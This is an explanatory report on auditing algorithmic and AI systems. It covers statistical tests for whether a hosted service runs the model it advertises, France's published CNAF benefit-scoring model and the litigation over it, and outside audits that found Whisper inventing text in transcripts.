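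Statistical comparison can be more sensitive. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the same questions many times to a service and to the published weights. They then count the positions at which two answers to the same question have the same character or text fragment, and use the averages to calculate a distance:

distance = agreement among the published model's answers + agreement among the service's answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets

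If the answers come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to zero. If the averages were 12, 14 and 9, for example, the distance would be 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. The test then estimates how often a distance that large would arise by chance.

In simulations with 25 questions and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized models and models that watermark their text with a hidden statistical pattern. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It could detect fine-tuning even when the training used code and the test used Wikipedia passages, so an outsider might detect the town's fine-tuning without knowing what the town had trained on.

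Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose services all passed. The company did not know of the research before publication.)

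Published weights made this audit possible because they gave the researchers a reference that no provider controlled. With a closed model, an outsider can compare a service's answers only with its earlier answers or with those from the developer's own service.

Yet a failed test does not show that the provider swapped the model. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's instructions can make text-based tests reject an honest service. Its test instead compares which software tools the models choose, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models evaluated. But *CertClaim* argues that new instructions or settings may change those choices as well. This is a serious difficulty for anyone testing a benefits system. Such a system always has its own instructions, so its answers would probably differ from those of the published model run without them, even if the town had not changed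 the weights.

A pass is weak evidence too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied both LLMmap and the test from Gao and colleagues to unofficial services selling access to well-known models, warns against treating a pass as proof that a service runs the model it advertises. A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that allows for differences in how honest providers run the same model. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest services. However, the test evaluates the service as a whole, so a customer cannot use it to find out which model wrote her answer.

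All these tests require the tester to put questions to the model. The claimant, who receives only a letter, can't do that. Even ordinary users of a commercial service usually see only a fixed interface and have no control over the full prompt or the logs, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

### One decision against 190

Suppose that, for a certain file, the published model answers "flag" 60% of the time, while the town's version does so 50% of the time. An auditor can run the published model as often as she likes, so she can treat the 60% as known. The number of times she has to query the town's system is

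n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 190

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the reference were a closed service that she also had to sample, she would need about 390 answers from each. Having the weights roughly halves how many times she has to query the town.

The claimant has only one answer from the model. If it is "flag", the published model was 1.2 times as likely to give it as the modified one. If she previously thought the town was equally likely to have used either model, she should raise her estimate that it used the published one only from 50% to about 55%.

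A charity could pool many claimants' results. Their files would differ, but the charity could run each one through the published model, add up the expected number of flags and compare the total with the actual number. It would need every claimant's file and the town's instructions. A regulator with the power to submit test files would find this much easier, whether the model was open or closed.

### Evidence about a single result

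Hardware attestation and proofs of inference can avoid the need for a large sample, because they record what a computer did.

Attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a processor. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with this key. If that software also hashes the model weights and adds their hash to the signed statement, an outsider can compare it with the hash of the published file. The outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. To show that the claimant's result came from this model, the town must also tie the result to that machine at that time, for example by having the attested software sign each result.

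A proof of inference is a mathematical certificate that a given set of weights, applied to a given input, produces a given output. The deployer creates it along with the result, and anyone can check it without trusting the deployer's hardware. Some versions keep the weights secret, so a town could prove that it used the same private model for everyone. If the weights are public, the claimant's expert can also confirm that the weights used in the proof are the ones the town named.

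The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which one proof took 41 minutes for a small image-recognition model, and they judged the methods too slow for large language models. That figure is four years old and a poor guide to current speeds. Even if proofs are now faster, the provider still has to agree to produce them, and a town that wants to hide a modification has no reason to agree.

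Neither method checks whether the input data is accurate, so Town A could give a valid proof of a score it calculated from an outdated file.

### X's published feed code

The social network X publishes the code that ranks posts in its "For You" feed. It first did so in 2023, when its owner, Elon Musk, pledged to keep the code current. X never updated it, according to Social Media Today. In January 2026 X released the code of a new system, and Musk promised a new release every four weeks with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, 2026). A release dated 15 May 2026 added a pipeline that outsiders can run from end to end, according to X's notes (2026).

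A person who thinks that X is hiding her posts can therefore study how the published system ranks posts, but she cannot check whether it explains what happened to hers. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that the ranking model analyses each user's history, including likes, replies, time spent, blocks and mutes. Whether a follower sees her post depends on that follower's history and on the other posts competing with it. To reproduce the ranking, she would need the follower's history and the competing posts as they stood when the ranking was made, as well as the weights on X's servers.

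If she runs the pipeline on the best data she can gather and gets a different ranking, she cannot tell whether X is running other code or her data is wrong. Only X could resolve this, by letting someone inspect its servers or by supplying an attestation from them.

### Running an old decision again

Once the claimant knows which model the town used, published weights have a clear advantage over a closed service, because anyone who kept a copy can still run the old version. Gao and colleagues point out that hosted models can change without notice when the provider trains them further or alters the software that runs them. A developer can also withdraw a closed model altogether. An appeal may take years, and by then nobody outside the company may be able to run the closed model that made the decision.

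Besides the published weights, a re-run requires the town's instructions, the claimant's file as it stood on the day, any fine-tuned weights the town used, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. If the town had turned the randomness off, a re-run should give the same answer, although small rounding differences between machines occasionally change the result.

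If the model's output was partly random, one re-run proves little, but a thousand can be informative. Suppose the model flags the claimant's file in 600 of them. The same file would then have gone unflagged four times in ten, so an appeal body has good reason to doubt a decision that rested on the flag alone. Her adviser can then add the document that was stuck in the post backlog and run the file another thousand times. If the flags fall to 50, the backlog is probably why she lost the payment.

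Outsiders sometimes obtain a system's code and prompts without the deployer's help. ProPublica obtained them for an AI tool that DOGE used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and experts who examined them found numerous flaws, including a reliance on older, general-purpose models unsuited to the task. By contrast, the federal workers who answered the "Fork in the Road" email can download Llama 2 and may still have their own replies, but they would also need DOGE's instructions and settings.

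Das and colleagues recommend that public inventories keep versioned records, so that a new entry does not erase the old one. Town A could do the same for individual decisions by printing the hash of the weights on each decision letter and storing the instructions, settings and inputs under the letter's reference number. An ombudsman could then repeat the calculation years later. But if the town overwrites its instructions whenever it edits them, nobody can recover the earlier versions from a public copy of the model.

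## What can a person work out from a published scoring model?

The claimant in Town A had to learn which formula the town used before she could recalculate anything. French families can skip that step because in January 2026 CNAF, the national family benefits fund, published the code and coefficients of the model that ranks households for checks. The model scores all 13.8 million households that receive benefits each month from the fund's local offices, called CAFs.

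Few cases could be more favourable to publication. CNAF built the model itself and published the version it was putting into use, so no supplier or unknown fine-tuning could make the working model differ from the public one. The model is also small enough for a household to work through its own inputs with a pocket calculator.

### From refusal to publication

French law lets anyone ask a public body for the documents it holds, including source code. Since 2016, a body that uses an algorithm to make or help make a decision about a person has also had to explain the algorithm's rules to that person on request. Both rights have exceptions, including one that lets a body withhold material whose release would hamper the search for offences.

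La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, asked CNAF for the code of the model then in use, and CNAF refused. In December 2022 CADA, the commission that reviews such refusals, sided with CNAF. According to *Mémoire en réplique*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's court brief for the association and its allies, CADA reasoned that the model could reveal fraud, even though its purpose was to find overpayments of any kind.

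CNAF handed over parts of older versions of its scoring program in March 2023. *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, by the member of parliament Couturier, relays the association's account of how the scoring worked. The coefficients ranged from −0.81 to +0.89. The program added up the ones that applied to a household and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

CNAF published the new model on its website on 15 January 2026, as an explanatory note and four programs. By then it had been fighting a lawsuit over the scoring for fifteen months. A working group of its ethics committee had also recommended wide and plainly written documentation to limit suspicion, according to the minutes, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025).

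CNAF did not publish the previous model, which the CAFs had used since late 2019. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of the disputed code in court five days after the January release. On 28 January, La Quadrature du Net had to ask for the old model again. A family visited by an inspector in 2024 therefore cannot use the January release to recompute the score that led to the visit.

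### What the model estimates

The model estimates the chance that a household's file contains an overpayment totalling at least 600 euros over at least six months. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) lists every input and the reason for including it. The model uses logistic regression, which adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability with a fixed formula. CNAF chose this method partly because people can read it.

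To set the weights, CNAF used 12,000 files that its staff selected at random and checked in full. Of these, 18% contained a long and large overpayment. The random selection matters because a model trained on past targeted checks would also reflect the habits of whoever chose the targets. CNAF then keeps the weights fixed for several years, so the results of new checks do not change them during that time.

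CNAF left out sex, nationality, address, previous checks, and behaviour such as how often someone logs in or telephones. Older versions had counted the days a recipient connected to the website and the emails she sent.

There are two sub-models because the errors themselves are changing. Since March 2025 recipients of the minimum income benefit and the in-work benefit have received income declarations that the system has already filled in from employers' records. (Five CAFs started the previous October.) Model 1 has 17 inputs and covers the months before this change, and model 2 has 11 and covers the months after it. The final score looks back two years and weights the two by time:

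score = (months before × model 1 score + months after × model 2 score) / 24

At the start of September 2026, the figures were 6 and 18 months for most of the country. Model 1 drops out altogether in March 2027.

CNAF stresses that the model plays only a small part. The CAFs made 31.5 million checks in 2024, and 166,000 of them, about 0.5%, came from the model. But 92% of all checks were automatic corrections after an exchange of data with other bodies, such as the employment service. Inspectors made 91,000 checks on site, and 46% of those came from the model. (CNAF also says that a third of the model's checks took place on site. These figures don't quite fit, since 46% of 91,000 is about 42,000, or a quarter of 166,000.) CNAF expects to move staff towards the model's checks as pre-filling makes other kinds of check obsolete.

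For a family, the 46% figure matters more because on-site checks are the intrusive kind. An inspector can come to the home, go through documents and question the neighbours. CNAF told the court that a check merely requires a recipient to answer an inspector's requests. The Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsman, disagreed, describing checks as a source of worry and an intrusion into private life.

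### A couple with a twenty-year-old

In an invented example, one partner in a couple works for a modest wage, the other has no job, and their twenty-year-old lives at home. Over the past year the household has received an average of 700 euros a month in benefits, including more than 250 euros of in-work benefit. Four facts on their file raise their score in model 2, and every other input falls into a category that leaves it unchanged.

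| Fact on the file | Odds ratio in model 2 |
|---|---|
| Partner without work | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 2.1 |
| Benefits of 200 to 1,400 euros a month | 1.8 |
| In-work benefit above 250 euros a month | 2.6 |

The model computes

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

where p is the estimated chance of a long and large overpayment. Each x is 1 if the household belongs to a given category and 0 if it doesn't, and each β is a coefficient. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a chance of 3% corresponds to odds of 3 to 97. Since the sum is a logarithm, adding a coefficient β to it multiplies the odds by e^β, which is the odds ratio in the table. The couple's four ratios multiply to

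1.3 × 2.1 × 1.8 × 2.6 ≈ 12.8

Their odds are therefore about 12.8 times those of a household in the reference category on every input. To get a probability, they also need the risk of that reference household, which depends on the constant β₀. CNAF's annex of ratios does not include it, so the couple would have to look for it in the program code. If the reference risk is assumed to be 3%, the calculation runs:

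- reference odds: 0.03 / 0.97 ≈ 0.031
- the couple's odds: 0.031 × 12.8 ≈ 0.395
- the couple's risk: 0.395 / 1.395 ≈ 28%

With an assumed reference risk of 1% the answer would be 11%, and with 5% it would be 40%. The assumption has no effect on the order in which model 2 ranks households, because β₀ is the same for all of them. (Until March 2027 it can make some difference, since the final score mixes two models.)

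The 28% is the estimated chance that the file contains a long and large overpayment, not the chance that the file will be checked. By the same estimate, there is a 72% chance that an inspector would find no such overpayment.

Each ratio is also easy to misread on its own. In the sample, 29% of families with more than 525 euros a month in family allowances had a long and large overpayment, against 18% overall, even though their ratio in model 1 is only 0.8. The ratio compares them with households that are identical in every other respect, and large families often differ in several respects that raise the score.

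The programs add detail that the note leaves out. For example, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh found in the code that the category for a student child covers only children over 16. The annex also rounds each ratio to one or two decimal places, and that rounding alone means the couple's product could be between about 11.4 and 14.2. The difference could matter near the cutoff for an inspector's list, so a careful reader would use the coefficients in the programs.

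### From a score to a check

Even if the couple know their exact score, they cannot tell whether to expect an inspector. The CAFs sort files from the highest score to the lowest and give staff the list, so the couple's chance of inspection depends on how their score compares with those of the other households on it. CNAF does not publish those scores, and could hardly do so without exposing people's files.

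A household's rank can change even if nothing in its file does. Suppose a CAF has time for 1,000 checks this month and the couple ranks 1,400th. Staff check the first 1,000 households, which then become ineligible for another check of this kind until a minimum period set by CNAF has passed (the period has been two years since March 2026). If no other score changes, the couple will rank 400th next month.

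Inspectors also have some freedom over which files they check. CNAF says they plan their rounds to save travel and use information besides the list. According to figures it gave the court for the old model, staff checked 28% of the files that scored between 0.6 and 0.7 within twelve months, 54% of those between 0.7 and 0.8, and 63% of those above 0.9. CNAF argues that humans decide, since nobody checked the other 37% of files above 0.9. Its opponents point out that the share checked rises with the score, and complain that the table mixes different kinds of checks and combines offices with different cut-offs.

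The November working group's minutes include both the 37% figure and a statement that staff check nearly all files in the top 1%. Both can be true if many files scoring above 0.9 fall outside the top 1%. In that case, inspectors have real discretion in the middle of the list but very little at the top.

A family that is checked cannot infer that its score was high, because staff also act on mismatches in the data and on reports from outside, and they check 6,000 files a year at random. La Quadrature du Net (2026), announcing a separate lawsuit, reports that police requests lead to several thousand CAF checks a year and that the police need only suspect someone of drawing benefits illegally to request a check.

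Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh points out that CNAF does not notify people of their scores, so the couple also have no official figure to compare with the 28% they calculated. They would have to ask for their data to find out whether the CAF's computer has the same facts on file. Espace de droits, a website carrying the logos of three French organisations, including Amnesty International France's foundation, offers recipients tools for such requests and for appeals.

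### What the couple could change

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Ustun, Spangher and Liu state recourse as an optimisation problem. Their models, like CNAF's, compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The person looks for the cheapest feasible change to her own inputs that moves the sum to the other side. For a household that wants to fall below a cut-off t, the problem is:

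minimise cost(a), subject to β₀ + β · (x + a) < t and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the household's current inputs, a is a change to them, and A(x) is the set of changes the household can make. A(x) excludes impossible changes, such as making a twenty-year-old younger.

CNAF's ranking has no fixed t, but suppose that inspectors reached every household above 20% and no others. The couple, at 28%, would need to cut its odds from 0.395 to 0.25. With the same assumed reference risk as before, any of these changes would be enough:

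| Change | Ratio before and after | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| The partner finds work | 1.3 → 0.8 | 19.6% |
| Benefits fall below 200 euros a month | 1.8 → 1 | 18.0% |
| The child moves out | 2.1 → 1 | 15.8% |
| The couple stops claiming in-work benefit | 2.6 → 1 | 13.2% |

None of this is useful advice. A partner without a job has better reasons to look for one than a lower risk score. The most effective change in the table is to give up money the couple is entitled to, and the savings on the score would arrive slowly because the model averages benefits over the past twelve months. (Each row also changes one input alone. In reality a new wage would alter the couple's benefits too.)

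Almost all the other inputs are of the same kind: retirement, income, guardianship, self-employment and childcare benefit. Some count against a household whose circumstances improve. Moving off the minimum income benefit registers as a change of entitlement, which carries a ratio of 1.5 in model 2, and moving off it and back on again carries a ratio of 1.8.

One input does depend on how people fill in a form. A recipient who thinks the pre-filled income is too high can correct it. CNAF multiplies a household's odds by 2.9 if it has lowered the pre-filled figure in at least two quarterly declarations, by more than 150 euros a month on average, and no specialist unit has examined the corrections. (The annex gives the condition as more than two declarations, so here too a reader needs the code.) Meeting this condition would raise the couple's risk from 28% to 53%.

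CNAF has a case for the factor. Its statisticians told the ethics committee that corrections to pre-filled income figures were very rare and mostly mistaken, according to the minutes in CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025). In the training sample, 48% of the households in this category had a long and large overpayment. But the sample dates from before pre-filling, so CNAF appears to have used the gap between what people declared and what the income records showed instead. People who misremembered their wages in 2022 may have little in common with people who correct a pre-filled figure in 2026. The committee also heard that the income records are sometimes wrong, usually because information arrives late.

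A recipient who knows about the 2.9 factor might leave an error in the pre-filled figure uncorrected and accept too little money. A better response would be to correct the figure, keep her payslips and ask the CAF to verify the correction, since the factor applies only to unverified corrections.

The arithmetic in the table is more useful when the couple's file is wrong. If the partner started work last spring and the CAF never updated the file, the couple can contest the error without changing anything about its life. It can also use the published ratios to work out that the error raised its risk from 19.6% to 28%. But the correction may come too late, because an inspector may already have visited by the time the couple finds the error.

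### Would publication help people cheat?

CADA's reason for keeping the old code secret is that people who know the rules will arrange their files to avoid detection, a common argument against publishing any scoring model. Such evasion would matter here, because CNAF attributes 26% of the frauds it detects to the model's checks.

Cheats can exploit little in the new model, for the same reason that honest people have little recourse. CNAF takes the amounts of benefit from its own payment records, so a fraudster could lower those inputs only by accepting less money. A claimant who conceals a partner does avoid the 1.3 for a partner without work, but she already had a much stronger motive to conceal him, because her benefits depend on it.

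The factor for income corrections is easier to exploit. Someone who wants to understate her income now knows that corrections averaging 140 euros a month don't trigger the 2.9 factor, and because CNAF freezes the weights for years, she could rely on this for some time. She would still face random checks and automatic comparisons with other bodies' data, neither of which depends on her score.

Most people on the list are not trying to cheat. Staff classed 7% of the model's checks in 2024 as fraud. The model is meant to find mistakes, and if recipients learn that a student child's summer job or an unreported change of housing often leads to an overpayment, they can report these changes in time. Early reporting would make the model less accurate, but only by preventing overpayments.

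The objection was stronger against the older versions, in which a recipient could change how often she visited the website or sent emails without losing anything. CNAF says it removed such inputs for ethical reasons, but removing them also made the model safer to publish. It is not known whether anyone has gamed the new version. CNAF plans to track the share of checked files that contain an overpayment. A fall in that share would be a warning sign of gaming, though more accurate declarations could also cause it.

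### The coefficients in court

On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They asked the court to overturn CNAF's tacit refusal to stop scoring households (Amnesty International, 2024). Ten more organisations, including three trade union bodies, have since intervened in support.

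When they filed, the organisations had coefficients only for versions from 2010 and 2014. After the January 2026 release, they could challenge the new model directly, and did so within fifteen days. A French law of 2008 forbids treating someone less favourably because of, among other things, their family situation or a particular vulnerability resulting from their economic situation. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh argues that any input that reflects such a criterion and has an odds ratio above 1 is direct discrimination, because it makes a check more likely. His brief lists inputs of this kind from the annex, including the partner without work, the child over 19, the amount of benefits and the in-work benefit. The list includes all four of the invented couple's ratios.

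CNAF replied that it needs these facts to calculate what a household is owed. The brief accepts that use but objects to using the same facts to decide whom to inspect, which isn't necessary for determining the household's entitlement.

Some items on the list are weaker than others. In model 1, the ratio for maintenance payments is 1.9 whether a household reports receiving maintenance or reports receiving none, and the two groups make up 55% of the sample. The brief treats this ratio as a penalty on separated families, but it probably applies to households that file quarterly declarations at all. The brief also says model 2 raises the score for salaried work, while CNAF's annex gives that ratio of 1.8 for self-employment. A court can check both points in a few minutes because each side is now arguing from the same public table.

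The table is much less useful for checking the most prominent charge, that the scoring singles out lone mothers. In the 2014 version, becoming widowed, divorced or separated multiplied the odds by 1.85. The new model has no such input. According to the minutes of the November working group, 98% of single-parent families fall into the "other situations" category of the input for the couple's employment, where the odds ratio is exactly 1. Nationality is not an input. Someone with only the coefficients could conclude that the model is neutral on both single parenthood and nationality.

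The organisations' evidence of indirect discrimination came from another document. In October 2025 CNAF's statisticians gave the ethics committee, on which some of the claimants sit, a study comparing all recipients with the households the old model scored highest and with the households that staff then checked. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh reports these figures from it:

| Group | Share of all households | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of the model's checks |
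|---|---|---|---|
| Single-parent families | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Lone women with children | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| Recipients of the minimum income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Households of one foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Couples with two French nationals | 29% | 16% | 17% |

The study also covered the new model, where the proportions barely change. According to CNAF, single-parent families make up 43% of the top 5% under model 1 and 40% under model 2.

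Outsiders could not have produced this table from the published weights, because they would also have needed to know how the inputs combine in real households. CNAF's annex gives the share of files in each category, for example that 7% receive more than 250 euros of in-work benefit and 6% include a child over 19. It does not give the share in both categories, or how many of those are lone mothers or foreign nationals. The organisations had wanted the old code so that they could run simulations, but simulations on invented households would not have provided these figures. The figures came from an internal study, which reached the organisations through seats on a committee.

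### CNAF's defence

CNAF does not dispute that the model targets some groups more than others. It told the court that the model targets low-income households more "by construction", because most benefits depend on income and errors occur in those benefits. In the random sample, 31% of single-parent files had a long and large overpayment, compared with 18% of all files. Staff had picked the files at random, so inspectors' suspicions did not cause the difference. CNAF attributes it to the benefits themselves, some of which have rules that are easier to get wrong.

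As CNAF reads French law, using a protected criterion is not discrimination if the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate. CNAF's aim is to pay each household the right amount with a limited number of staff. It kept a sensitive input only where benefit rules explained the link with overpayments, so it dropped sex and address. Nationality can also affect entitlement, but CNAF considered it especially sensitive and removed it.

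Critics on the ethics committee asked why the model targets only overpayments when recipients also lose money through errors. CNAF answered that recipients or the CAFs eventually correct 90% of underpayments without a check, but only 40% of overpayments. Checks can also benefit families, since a quarter of the money corrected through all checks in 2024 was owed to recipients.

CNAF also argues that other ways of choosing which households to check would harm people too. If it chose those with the largest benefits, or chose at random, it would check more families with no income, which the model rarely selects because they have little to misreport. If inspectors chose, their own biases might affect whom they checked.

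These are serious arguments, but the real difference in risk explains only part of the difference in checks. Single-parent families make up 16% of households and 27% of those with a long and large overpayment, but 49% of the model's checks. Their share is so high because staff check only the households with the highest scores, which tend to have several of the factors that raise a score. CNAF expects single-parent families' share of checks to fall from about 50% if staff check the top 1% of households to between 40% and 43% if they check the top 5%. But checking the top 5% means 690,000 checks instead of 138,000, so the number of single-parent families checked would rise from about 69,000 to nearly 290,000.

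Whether that is justified depends on how many more overpayments the model finds than a random draw would. CNAF plans to measure this for the new model in use. One committee member said that no algorithm can satisfy every standard of fairness at once and that somebody has to choose between them. The published coefficients show the choice CNAF made, but a judge would need the comparison with random selection to decide whether that choice was necessary.

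In October 2025, before the release, the Défenseure des droits told the court that CNAF had not shown the extra checks on protected groups to be necessary and appropriate, and had not disproved indirect discrimination. The organisations add that the state wrote the complicated rules and cannot use the resulting mistakes as a reason to inspect the people who make them. They also contend that the score is itself an automated decision of the kind EU data protection law restricts. According to its opponents, CNAF objected that the internal study was neither reliable nor significant. The ethics committee's working group made the narrower point that figures from the old model's checks may not carry over to the new one.

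The main claims in the case concern the decision to use the old model, whose weights CNAF still had not released when the organisations filed their brief of 30 January 2026. The organisations use the new coefficients only in a fallback argument, that the court should end the scoring from 1 January 2026 if every other ground fails. La Quadrature du Net (2026) welcomed the publication but said transparency alone was not enough, and expected a public hearing in the spring of 2026. It is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has since ruled on case 498440.

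## What have outside tests of open models found, and did the findings help the people affected?

The organisations that sued CNAF could base arguments on its coefficients because each one has a plain meaning. The weights of a speech recogniser or a large language model have no such plain meaning, so outsiders have to run the model to find its faults. Since 2023 they have found serious ones, including invented sentences in transcripts and a preference for white applicants' names. But the best-documented correction of an individual's record came about because a patient read her own medical letter, saw something false and complained.

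### What a tester can do with the weights

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify audits by the access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers its units produce while processing an input) and the ability to fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the system's development and deployment, such as training data and internal test results.

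Black-box access would be enough to test the benefits formula, because a tester could submit two claims that differ by one missing document and see the score rise by 3. A large network accepts far too many inputs for this to work, and Casper and colleagues argue that testers who see only outputs have to guess which inputs matter. A tester with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how much a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. She can follow them towards inputs that make the model fail instead of trying inputs one by one.

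She also doesn't need anyone's permission, can repeat a test on exactly the same version, and can keep confidential records on her own machine. She can change only one part of the model and measure the difference.

Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser, sometimes writes fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, recorded the model's activations and found a small set of features that distinguished the clips on which it invented text. They shifted those features while the model ran. In one large version of Whisper, the share of clips without speech that produced text fell from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports reducing such errors by more than 80% by changing the model itself,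 with no loss of accuracy. Neither team could have made these changes through a service that returns only text.

All this access is to the published model, not to the system that a hospital or town has built from it.

| Kind of access | To the published model | To a system built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Unlimited | Only if the vendor or deployer lets outsiders use the system |
| White-box | Full | Only to the parts that nobody has changed |
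| Outside-the-box | What the developer documents | What the vendor and deployer disclose |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, since queries give concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. That system may lack a fault that its base model has, or have faults of its own. Casper and colleagues would not dispute this, because they also want auditors to have deployment details. A few hundred queries to the deployed system would usually help an affected person more than the weights of its base model.

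### Sentences nobody spoke

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023 for *Careless Whisper* (2024). The recordings averaged ten seconds and came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others formed a comparison group. The archive also holds transcripts made by people, so the team knew what each speaker had said.

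The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice, looked for cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said, and checked those cases by hand. The method worked because Whisper usually transcribed real speech the same way each time but invented different text on each run. One speaker said a few words about bread and peanut butter. Whisper got them nearly right both times, then added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl on the first run and one about egg wash on the second. The method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs, so the totals are probably too low.

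The check confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The two runs produced 312 faulty transcripts of these recordings, and 38% of those transcripts contained something harmful. Some included invented violence, such as a killer added to a story about a boy and an umbrella. Others contained invented names, relationships or illnesses, or had the speaker thanking the audience for watching, as if presenting a video.

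Recordings of people with aphasia led to invented text more often than those of the comparison group (1.7% against 1.2%). Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses are the cause. Silence or background noise took up 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia and 15% of one from the comparison group, and recordings with a larger share of it were more likely to lead to invented text. The researchers expect the same problem for other people who pause often, including very old people and those speaking a second language.

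An error rate of 1% per recording is higher than it sounds. A ten-minute conversation contains sixty ten-second pieces. If each has a 1% chance of producing an invention, and the pieces are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

This illustrates how Whisper performed in the spring of 2023, not how a medical product that adds its own training and checks would perform.

The best-known audit of an open model, Koenecke and colleagues' study of Whisper, used OpenAI's hosted service and did not need the weights. The team tested closed services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI in the same way, on 187 recordings chosen because Whisper had invented text when transcribing them. They found no comparable inventions, but the choice of recordings favours the competitors, which might have failed on others.

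Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, later made a fairer comparison in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*. They put 6,185 recordings through all six services and again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts. They confirmed 56 cases, a rate of at least 0.9%, and 53 of these were in recordings of speakers with aphasia. Adding a few seconds of silence to recordings produced more cases. Although the paper appeared in June 2026, its transcripts date from October 2023, so it confirms the earlier finding but can't show how the services perform now.

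OpenAI had fixed much of the fault before the study appeared. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings, which had produced invented text in 312 of 374 runs that spring. Only 12 recordings still did, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. The researchers attribute the improvement to updates that OpenAI made in late November. Users of the hosted service got the fix automatically, but anyone running a downloaded copy had to replace it.

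### The vendor that erased the recordings

The study's findings became a medical concern in October 2024, when Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used a tool based on Whisper. Nabla, the tool's maker, estimated that it had transcribed 7 million medical visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper where errors could affect important decisions. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.

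Nabla erased the original audio, citing data safety. A patient who disputed a sentence in her notes had no recording to compare it with. Whisper's public weights couldn't help her either, because she would need the audio to run the model herself.

Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own model from Whisper with 7,000 hours of medical recordings, and that the transcript did not go directly into the patient's record. Its software splits each note into facts and keeps only those it can confirm from the transcript and the patient's other information. The company stores audio if the clinician opts in and the patient consents. It argued that keeping every recording by default would create more privacy problems than it solved.

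Two days later Nabla reported that it had run the 187 recordings through its own model. Reviewers compared its transcripts with the correct ones in three rounds and found no invented text. The company concluded that Whisper's weaknesses could not be used to judge its product.

Nabla is right in principle, but its test is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI's hosted Whisper had passed 175 of the same 187 recordings ten months earlier. The recordings were interviews with people telling stories, not consultations, and Nabla tested a model that outsiders can't download. Checking a note against the transcript also helps little if the invented sentence is already in the transcript.

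Still, the episode is some of the better evidence that open weights help patients. Nabla says it spent three years and five million dollars on its own model because of Whisper's well-documented limitations, though Whisper had been out for only two years, so its faults can't explain the whole effort. The weights gave the company a model it could repair, and patients may have had more accurate notes as a result, but they had to rely on Nabla's claim that the notes were better.

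### Whisper in 2026

Developers still use Whisper widely, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that its defects spread because developers have trained other models on its transcripts. These models don't always inherit the defects, though. *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that one of them, Distil-Whisper, invents less text than the original on long recordings.

The fault also persisted in some form after the 2023 updates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. Aparin and colleagues measured 86.88% for the same version before their repair. As the gap between these figures shows, the rate depends heavily on the choice of clips and settings, and neither figure is an estimate of how often a clinic's notes contain invented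 text.

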